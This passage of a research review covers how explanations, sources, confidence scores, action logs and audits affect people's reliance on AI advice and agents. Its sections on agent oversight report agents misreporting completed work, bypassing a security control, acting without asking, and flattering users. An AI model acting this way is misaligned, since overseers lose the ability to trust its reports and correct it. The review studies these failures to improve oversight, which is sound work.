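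The third stage is harder to interpret because every group received some aid, so an improvement could come from the aid or from having another chance to think. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used a similar staged design. One of its analyses kept only the 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, for the same reason as Schemmer and colleagues.

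### Early experiments

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues showed students slides of terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its verdict. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Students who had learned why the aid might err distrusted it less and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

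Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested a different kind of explanation in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. All of them saw the same predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated them from features such as the number of bathrooms. Participants who saw the workings of a simple model were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow them more closely. They were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected information overload, since the numbers on display may have distracted people from what was unusual about the apartment.

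Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, paired participants with an AI about as accurate as they were. A person and the AI could do better together than either alone if they made different mistakes. The teams outperformed both, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues also observed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best human-AI team.

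Simple arithmetic shows why an accurate AI can make explanations look more useful than they are. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and an explanation raises acceptance by *d* percentage points for right and wrong recommendations alike. If every rejection of a wrong recommendation leads to the right answer, as in a yes-or-no task, accuracy changes by

a × d − (1 − a) × d = (2a − 1) × d

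If an AI is right 80% of the time, a 5-point rise in acceptance of its recommendations improves users' accuracy by 3 points, even though users are no better at spotting errors. If the AI is right half the time, accuracy doesn't improve. An experimenter can therefore make the same explanation look helpful or useless by changing the share of wrong recommendations.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice that an AI had derived from several types of data, either combined into one recommendation or split by type. Adding explanations increased appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points for combined advice and 3.8 points for split advice. But the effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. According to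 the paper, the gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Explanations also did not measurably reduce how often participants overrode wrong advice, so in this case they brought a small gain without a clear drawback.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Older explanations were often charts or highlighted words that someone had to add to a system, whereas chatbots explain their answers by default. They usually give reasons why an answer is correct, which may not be the reasons the model produced it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how reliance changes with these explanations and with links to sources.

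The study's 308 participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, a fictional chatbot called Theta gave them an answer, which was wrong half the time. The answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search elsewhere. They did not answer the questions before seeing Theta's answers, so the study measures only whether their answers matched Theta's.

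| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Agreement levels would differ for ordinary questions.

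Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by about 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, so they helped people tell the two apart. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that reduction, but it also increased agreement with right answers.

Which version is best depends on how often the system is right. The last column of the table is calculated by assuming that people would behave the same way with a more accurate Theta. Users get the most answers right with sources alone when half of Theta's answers are wrong, and with sources and an explanation once Theta is right more than about 57% of the time. A provider of an accurate system could therefore help its users get more answers right by adding explanations, but also make them more likely to accept the system's remaining errors.

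Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a correct answer, they wanted to ask one 71% of the time if it gave no explanation and 28% of the time if it did. When no sources were provided, participants rated the justification for wrong answers about as highly as that for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale).

In about three quarters of the cases with sources, participants opened no links, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link got the answer right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to open links. Theta's links were also unusually good. All were real and relevant, and they mostly contained accurate information. Irrelevant or invented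 links might make an answer seem more credible without giving readers a way to check it.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with the self-contradicting answers 69.7% of the time and with the other explained wrong answers 83.3% of the time. Some evidently noticed the contradictions, but the researchers did not create these on purpose, so differences between the questions could also have contributed to the gap.

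### The average effect of explanations

Experiments use different tasks, people and explanations, so researchers have pooled their results in meta-analyses. These express results as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compares AI advice with an explanation to the same kind of advice without one. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved accuracy by an effect size of 0.09, enough to move an average participant from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of the group without explanations. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant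 difference. Showing which features influenced the AI, giving similar examples, and describing what would have changed its recommendation all had effects close to zero.

Explanations have a clearer relationship with trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Explanations may therefore raise people's trust in a system without making them much better at using it.

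Other meta-analyses compare how well people perform when working with an AI with how well either performs alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments. On average, the combinations did better than humans alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (an effect size of 0.23). AI advice therefore usually helped people, but in many experiments the AI would have done better without them.

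The outcome depended strongly on whether the human or the AI was better at the task. The combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better, and beat both by 0.46 when the human was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

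Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in the 2024 review. That comparison is weaker than Haag's because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to repeat the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI. The pattern was similar. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This finding is exploratory, and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. If the AI was usually more accurate than the participants, explanations could also have produced this gain by making people more likely to accept its advice, whether or not it was right.

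### Why explanations raise acceptance

One account is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. Someone who can give reasons usually knows more than someone who can't, so people may trust a system more when it gives reasons, even before they examine them. Conversely, 28 of Theta's users wrote in comments that they departed from its answer when it gave no explanation, and 29 wrote that they did so when it gave no sources.

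In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether the appearance of reasons is enough to gain people's trust. Thirty participants used a prototype that recommended food and received no explanation, a real one, or one that carried no information. The empty and real explanations led to similar levels of trust. The groups were small, and the study measured reported trust, so it doesn't establish that participants would have acted on bad advice.

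Visible effort may have a similar effect. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Buell and Norton simulated travel and dating websites, some of which showed their work while the user waited, such as which airlines they were searching. People sometimes preferred these sites to ones that returned the same results instantly. Buell and Norton attributed this to the impression of effort and to a feeling that effort deserved something in return. They measured how much people valued the service, not whether they believed its results, but an agent that displays its steps gives the same impression of hard work.

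Matschak and colleagues' car experiment offers more direct evidence about behaviour. Participants who found the AI more transparent also rated it as more competent and assigned it more responsibility for the result. Both views were associated with abandoning more right answers for wrong advice. Among participants with the same levels of trust and assigned responsibility, however, those who found the AI more transparent abandoned fewer. In the statistical model, the harmful effect through these two views is +0.43 and the remaining, helpful effect is −0.26, for a net effect of +0.17. Transparency was also associated, to the same extent, with accepting more right advice.

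That experiment randomized only whether people saw an explanation. It measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire at the end, so people who had already relied on the AI may have rated it highly to justify their choice. Explanations changed perceived transparency only modestly, by 0.19. Multiplying this by the net effect of transparency on accepting wrong advice gives an effect of only about 0.03 for showing an explanation.

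An explanation can also fail to raise trust, or make a system look incompetent. According to Irlenbusch, in one experiment on classifying film reviews, highlighted keywords and confidence scores could lower people's trust when the model's logic seemed unintuitive. In another, explaining how a hiring algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics did not increase acceptance.

A second account is that people do not read explanations closely enough to find their faults. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), readers of long explanations tend to believe plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic. The Brazil answer fits this description, since checking it required only one division, and people still agreed with about 70% of the self-contradicting answers. Lack of engagement cannot explain everything, because someone who ignored an explanation completely would behave as if it were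 absent. But if people respond to an explanation's presence and fluency without reading it critically, that would explain why a bad explanation can raise acceptance almost as much as a good one.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this lack of engagement is a choice rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, much as in the rule for when checking is worthwhile. They have no reason to examine an explanation if doing so takes as much effort as the original task. The researchers predicted that overreliance would fall if an explanation made checking much easier than doing the task unaided.

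In five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In a large maze, tracing a route by eye takes time. If the AI also draws its route, a participant can follow the line and see whether it passes through a wall. Written directions describe the same route but take more work to follow.

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and the reward for a right answer. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. A larger reward also reduced it. If overreliance were simply a fixed bias, changing the difficulty and the reward should not have made such a difference.

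In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld turned this idea into a general theory. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. A faithful, readable account of the AI's reasoning may not do so. Suppose a model classifies a review as fake and highlights the word "luxury". The reader knows what influenced the model but not whether the review is fake. By contrast, a drawn route can let the reader check whether an exit is reachable without revealing how the AI found the route.

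Fok and Weld also think that for most decisions people make with AI advice, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. For example, no explanation can prove today that a borrower will repay a loan in five years, even if it shows the model's reasoning more clearly. On this view, one would expect the near-zero average in Haag's meta-analysis, because the experiments mostly used explanations unsuited to checking the answer.

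Reliance can be judged by its outcome, in which case accepting advice that turns out to be wrong is a mistake. It can also be judged as a strategy, in which case accepting that advice was reasonable if the AI was more likely to be right than the person and no better information was available. A client who accepts a booking from an agent that is right 99% of the time may be following a good strategy even when the booking is wrong, but accepting it still counts as an error in the overreliance rate.

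The verifiability theory fits much of the evidence. Sources, which let Theta's users check a claim, reduced their agreement with wrong answers, but explanations without sources did not. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations more often also reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more often reported relying on it less. These were correlations, so sceptical people may have been more inclined to look at the evidence.

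But verifiability alone does not explain why empty explanations raise trust, or why people agree more with wrong answers that come with reasons. The competence account seems necessary to explain these effects. People also don't always check when they can, as the unopened links show. Most plausibly, reasons raise acceptance by default, and people resist this only when checking is easy enough and seems worth the trouble.

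### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the system's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. It can help people decide which answers to doubt, even though it gives no reasons and doesn't verify the answer. If an AI is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence and 60% of the time when it reports 60%, the client can focus on the less certain answers.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared confidence scores with explanations in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. In their first experiment, 72 participants predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Confidence scores led people to rely on the AI more when it was more likely to be right. An explanation that showed how much each feature, such as education or age, influenced the AI's prediction did not have this effect.

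However, better calibration did not make the final decisions more accurate. Cases that were difficult for the AI tended to be difficult for the participants too, so when a low score led them to use their own judgement, it was often no better than the AI's. A confidence score helps only if the person can do something useful with a doubtful answer, such as checking a document or asking an expert.

Confidence scores can also be too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three options for each. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

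| Average stated confidence | AI's actual accuracy | Advice adopted | Gain in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

When the AI misstated its confidence by ten points in either direction, people lost between a third and a half of the benefit they would have had from its advice. They followed more incorrect advice when it overstated its confidence and rejected more correct advice when it understated it. Only about a quarter of people using the overconfident AI noticed that its scores were too high. Trust did not differ significantly among people shown overstated, understated and accurate confidence, so a provider who surveyed users about their trust would not have detected the problem.

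In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on its performance. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People using the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, and their overall results did not improve. They had learned that the confidence scores were unreliable, but they also trusted the answers less. Correcting the scores would avoid this side effect, because the client would not have to work out how much to discount them.

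Language models can state a confidence, in words or numbers, that has little to do with their accuracy, as in Ahuja's tests with company filings. A provider therefore needs to test a confidence score on the kind of work the service does before showing it to clients.

### From advice to delegation

Some of these findings probably carry over to delegated services. Fluent reasons are as likely to reassure someone reading an agent's explanation as someone reading a chatbot's answer, and a longer list of completed steps can suggest care whether or not the steps were right. The effort of checking should matter at least as much as it did in the studies, because a client who delegated a task to save time has less reason to examine an explanation than a participant paid to look at each case.

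The experiments also differ in other ways from how clients use a service. Most participants have formed an opinion before they see the advice, so they have a reason to look again if it disagrees with them. Maya made no first choice for the advice to contradict, so the experiments may understate how easily clients accept errors. The advice was also wrong much more often than a good service's would be. Theta was wrong half the time, and a client who sees one wrong result in a hundred tasks may look for errors less, and with better reason.

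An explanation of a result also covers only part of what a client needs to know about delegated work. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them treated its explanations as at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers. This mistake may do little harm when the question is factual, because a reader can check whether the reasons are true without knowing how the model arrived at them. But an agent has also taken actions, and an explanation of its choice can leave them out. "I chose this flight because it was the cheapest" may be a good reason, but Maya would not learn from it that the agent cancelled her old ticket before confirming the new one.

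Rejecting finished work may also take more effort than rejecting a recommendation. A client may have to undo the work and do the task again, while a participant only has to give another answer.

People can also decide to rely on a service before it produces a result. Matschak and colleagues point out that users of agents increasingly decide whether to hand over a whole process, rather than judging each recommendation as users of advice do. An explanation of one result comes after that decision, so it can influence only the next one. Before deciding, the client needs information about how well the service performs on such tasks. In experiments that Irlenbusch reviews, feedback on performance increased people's reliance on AI but rarely removed their wish to keep control. In one of these experiments, participants also underused human agents who were demonstrably better than they were, so reluctance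 to delegate is not always distrust of AI.

People may also want to delegate for reasons unrelated to quality. Irlenbusch describes an experiment in which people whose decisions led to bad financial outcomes were treated more leniently if they had delegated to a machine, while delegating to another person gave them no comparable protection. An explanation might strengthen this motive by giving the client a way to justify the decision if the work goes wrong. The client would then be more likely to accept the recommendation, even without believing the work was any better.

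The meta-analyses contain little direct evidence on delegation. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The larger 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, compared with both people alone and whichever of the two performed better alone. This finding is also exploratory, and it concerns dividing a task rather than handing all of it over.

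Sources helped Theta's users because they led to evidence that Theta had not written. The clearest lesson for delegated services is that a client who wants to know what an agent did needs similar evidence about its actions. The closest equivalent is the action log.

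## Whether summaries and action logs help people find errors

An action log can contain the evidence of a mistake without the client ever finding it. Suppose Maya opens her agent's log to check the new flight. She has four things to do:

1. Locate the step that matters, such as the moment the agent picked a fare, among dozens of clicks and page loads.
2. Recall the requirement that the step had to meet. She needed to arrive before the ceremony, although she may never have typed that.
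3. Compare the step with the requirement.
4. Notice what is missing. If the agent never opened the baggage page, the log has no entry about baggage for her to find.

Catching some errors requires only one or two of these. When it requires all four, a reader who manages each one 80% of the time, independently, catches only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of such errors. A summary can help by pointing to the right step, if its writer knew which step that was.

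### Checking a computer-use agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people find errors using summaries and action logs in the three studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its display lists the plan, describes each action in text and summarises groups of actions. It also stores screenshots, which users can open by clicking an icon beside the matching action.

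In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, among completed attempts, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 savings calculations were wrong.

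The failed pizza order shows how a careful reader can still miss an error. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, so the cart should have held three items. According to the log, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. The participant knew the requirement and had found the right line in the log, but that line matched the order, so the error was visible only in the browser.

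Magentic-UI's log mixes the record of actions with text descriptions of them, so it is less independent of the agent than a bare list of commands. But a bare list might not have exposed this error either, because it would show three clicks on "add to cart" and not necessarily that the shop had accepted all three.

The other two tasks failed mostly because the agent had not done something or had made an assumption without saying so. For most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the page's appetiser section, although the heading was in view. In six aquarium runs, it could not find the child's ticket price and estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one after a prompt from Magentic-UI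 and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Participants noticed some of the flaws they accepted. One saw that the agent had returned five of six relevant recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Another noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. A measure of overreliance would count both as accepted errors, although the first participant may have wanted less than the instructions required.

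### Three ways to summarise a log

Participants found the full log long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays for the second study. Each linked to screenshots with the relevant details highlighted.

- The Flowchart drew the agent's main actions as boxes in the order they happened.
- The Citation display explained the result in a paragraph with a brief account of the process. Clicking an underlined phrase opened the evidence for it.
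- The Specification listed the requirements that the result had to meet, with a tick beside each one that the agent had met. Below them it listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wanted no guest passes.

Participants used each display to judge three finished tasks, two done incorrectly and one done correctly. They could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The full log was always available.

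| Display | Correct judgements of wrong results | Correct judgements of right results | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants did best with the Specification, but they took over two minutes longer per task with it than with the other displays. Each display had its own set of tasks, so the Specification's tasks may have been easier. On wrong results, the Specification and the Flowchart differed by six answers out of 23.

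Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the percentages. Six of the twelve justified accepting a wrong result by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A reasonable process can still include a mistake, such as copying the wrong price from the right website. The Flowchart makes the order of steps easy to follow, which helps readers locate a step but does little to remind them of the requirement. The Specification shows the requirement and can mark it as unmet.

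Leaving out the process also caused problems. Some participants could not connect the Specification's separate items with what the agent had done, and they went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation display. Participants liked the full log least on average, but the eight who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first because of its detail.

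### Faster checks without more errors found

For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked a Specification to the full log, so that clicking a requirement scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with this display and four with a version of the original. Half the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the browser freely.

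| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when recognising a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from their rejecting two fewer correct results. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

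The researchers express the differences as Hedges' g, a standardised difference corrected for small samples. When participants recognised an error, the time they took fell by a medium amount (g = −0.65). Over all tasks, the reduction was smaller (g = −0.29). Accuracy rose (g = 0.18), and so did confidence in wrong results that participants accepted (g = 0.85, a large effect).

With 12 people, these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the time to recognise an error runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new display might have saved a great deal of time or none. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display might have improved accuracy substantially or reduced it somewhat. The interval for confidence, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The confidence estimate compares 11 errors that people missed with one display to 11 that they missed with the other. Several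 of these errors must have come from the same people, and those missed with one display may have been harder to find.

Confidence plausibly rose because the display could repeat the agent's mistakes in a more reassuring form. The researchers filled in the requirements by hand and followed the log even where it was wrong, so if the log falsely recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick for it. Participants also tended to check whatever had a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere in the task.

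In terms of the checking rule, the display may have lowered c, the time and effort a check takes, while q, the chance of catching an error, stayed at 54%. A quicker check that catches as many errors is a benefit. But a client who becomes more confident in wrong results may underestimate p, the chance of an error, and check less often next time. The study did not follow anyone long enough to show whether this happens.

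The study could also have hidden a benefit because many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which would have narrowed any difference between the displays. Several doubted that they would make that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". Three studies of a dozen technology workers using one agent cannot show that this is true of agents in general, but people who were looking for errors with the full log in front of them still missed nearly half.

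### How much reasoning to show

Many AI systems also display a reasoning trace, the text a model produces before its answer. Unlike an action log, a trace contains the model's argument and may record no actions. But traces pose the same problem of length, and researchers have tested them on far more people.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems of the kind used in US law school admissions, with help from an AI chat. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw a short summary of the reasoning, and people in a third saw the full reasoning trace before they could reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems so that the AI got five of the ten right in every group. They expected both the summary and the full trace to improve people's scores.

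| | Answer only | With summary | With full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust without improving scores. People who saw full traces scored lowest but thought they had done about as well as everyone else. In all three groups, people's confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right. When a right and a wrong answer by the same person are picked at random, the person was more confident in the right one only 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

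The result for full traces is harder to interpret than the result for summaries. GPT-5's full reasoning is not available, so the full traces came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5. The two models scored the same on these problems, but one model's reasoning may have been less clear. The button that hid the answer could also have affected the result. The comparison between summaries and bare answers has neither problem.

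Other evidence on full traces is less negative. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati asked high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones, and people who also saw the full trace accepted 76%. The participants' overall accuracy was 53.8% without the trace and 60.4% with it.

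Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces "persuasive but not informative". Their figures allow a milder reading, that the trace helped people recognise right answers but did not help them catch wrong ones. The figures imply that people accepted about 53% of wrong answers without the trace and 55% with it. Each group had only 25 people, so the difference in accuracy could also be chance. People shown summaries of the trace had an accuracy of 56.2%, closer to that of people shown only the answer.

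People can be very good at finding errors in a short text that contains everything they need. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in worked solutions averaging about four steps. Each error was either a wrong calculation or a claim that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Fifty participants compared six formats. When the solution was a plain sequence of steps, they picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of sound solutions. When the solution began with a plan and then carried it out, they found 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of sound solutions.

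The plan-based format was the favourite of 26% of participants, compared with 22% for the plain steps. A provider who chose a format by asking users for their favourite would therefore have chosen one of the worst for finding errors. The percentages come from fewer than 50 answers per format, and the formats differed in wording and length, so the exact gap is uncertain.

These conditions are much easier than those a client faces when checking an agent's log. Lim and colleagues' participants needed only to compare lines on the same screen. A typical coding session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection had 59 actions, and the client may not have written down the requirement that an action violated. Shortening the text would not supply a missing requirement. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Nyanyo and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that length alone may not be enough to support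 critical thinking, although medium-length explanations may have an advantage under some conditions.

### Failures that users overlook

Participants in these experiments knew they should judge whether an answer was right. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examined people who used agents for their own work, where nobody tells them to expect an error. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find accounts of agents that had not behaved as the user expected. It found 6,623 incidents, which the researchers sorted into 23 types. In about 10% of the incidents, the agent had misreported its actions. One user discovered only later that an agent had not changed one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

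Reddit posts can only describe failures that somebody noticed, so Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 types of failure, users tended to rate the more serious ones as harder to notice (rank correlation of −0.61). The failures they rated as both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking consequential actions without asking and misreporting completed work.

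These ratings are opinions about how noticeable the failures were, and nobody measured whether the users would have caught them. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type. People may also assume that failures they cannot see are dangerous, which would produce the same correlation even if hidden failures were no more harmful than visible ones.

The survey offers firmer evidence that users forget failures they have experienced. Before seeing any scenarios, participants had to describe a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of delegation, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. After participants read the scenarios, each of the 23 types was recognised from experience by at least one of them. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 said it had happened to them, but nobody had mentioned it earlier. Some may have recognised a failure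 only because the scenario suggested it. Still, a client's memory of past failures seems a weak basis for estimating how often a service goes wrong.

Mittal and colleagues criticise raw logs for listing events in the order they happened, which leaves users to work out how each one relates to what they delegated. One survey participant had stopped relying on the agent's summaries and now always compared the old and new versions of the files before accepting a change. That comparison would reveal an unchanged file even if the agent had reported changing it. The participant whose pizza order was missing an item would also have caught the error by comparing the cart with the order.

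The people who build agents may need different records from those who use them. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 employees of a technology company who had built systems of several cooperating agents. One thought that developers needed detailed records to isolate bugs, while ordinary users would benefit more from higher-level summaries. Another wanted logs that let both groups follow the agents' communication step by step. Developers often open a log knowing that something has failed, so detail helps them find the cause, but users usually don't know whether anything has failed, and detail gives them more to search.

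### Why robot operators may do better

Research on people who supervise robots and unmanned vehicles has given more encouraging results. Much of it draws on the idea of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In 2014, Chen and colleagues used this idea in their situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) identifies SAT as one of two main approaches to making such agents transparent.

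SAT has three levels of information, and *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) sets out a similar scheme based on Endsley's levels. For a delivery drone, the levels might look like this:

- Current state: the drone is over the river with 40% of its battery left.
- Reasoning: it is taking a longer route because the direct one crosses closed airspace.
- Projection: it should arrive at 2:20 pm with 15% of its battery left.

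Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a plan and an alternative, and its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight. As the display added levels of information, participants made better choices and trusted the agent more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. A later review by van de Merwe and colleagues also found the wider evidence promising, with signs of better situation awareness and performance and no clear increase in mental workload.

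More information can help people catch an agent's mistakes, and several differences might explain why it helped in Mercado and colleagues' study. Participants practised on one display and used it for the same kind of mission, so they could learn where to look. The agent's mistakes arose from overlooking information that the participants had, such as the commander's intent, whereas several aquarium visitors never thought about state residency. The participants also compared two plans before either went ahead, which is easier than searching a finished task for an error that may not be there.

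The source of the display may also matter. A fuel gauge's sensor can malfunction, but the gauge stays on the control panel even when the vehicle fails to refuel. An agent that writes its own report, however, can leave out what it failed to do. None of these experiments varied training, type of task and source of the display separately, so they cannot show which of these differences matters most.

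Letting people choose what to look at might bring some of the same benefit with less reading. In *Demand-Driven Transparency For Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2018) compared operators who asked for information about particular parts of an agent's reasoning with operators who had to review all of it in a fixed order, and judged the interactive version promising. But to use it well, an operator has to know what to ask. Someone who supervises the same kind of vehicle every day can learn that, but a client who delegates a flight booking one day and a tax form the next has much less chance to.

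## How audits, certificates and disclosure statements change trust

A client who can't find the errors in one task can still learn from an audit report how the service performs over many tasks. The auditor usually has more time, skill and access than the client. Most clients don't read the report itself, but see a figure such as "98% accurate" or a label on the provider's website.

### What an audit establishes

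An auditor checks a service against a standard. For a booking agent, the standard might be that each ticket meets every requirement in the customer's request. The auditor applies the standard to a sample of tasks done by one version of the service on particular dates. A different standard, sample, version or date could give a different result.

Suppose an auditor finds that an agent got 98% of the sampled bookings right, and a company then uses the agent to make 500 bookings. If these resemble the sample, the company should expect about 10 errors (500 × 0.02). It can't tell from the audit which bookings are wrong, because the auditor never saw them. An accurate figure can help the company decide how readily to accept results in general, but it doesn't change d′, the company's ability to tell correct results from incorrect ones.

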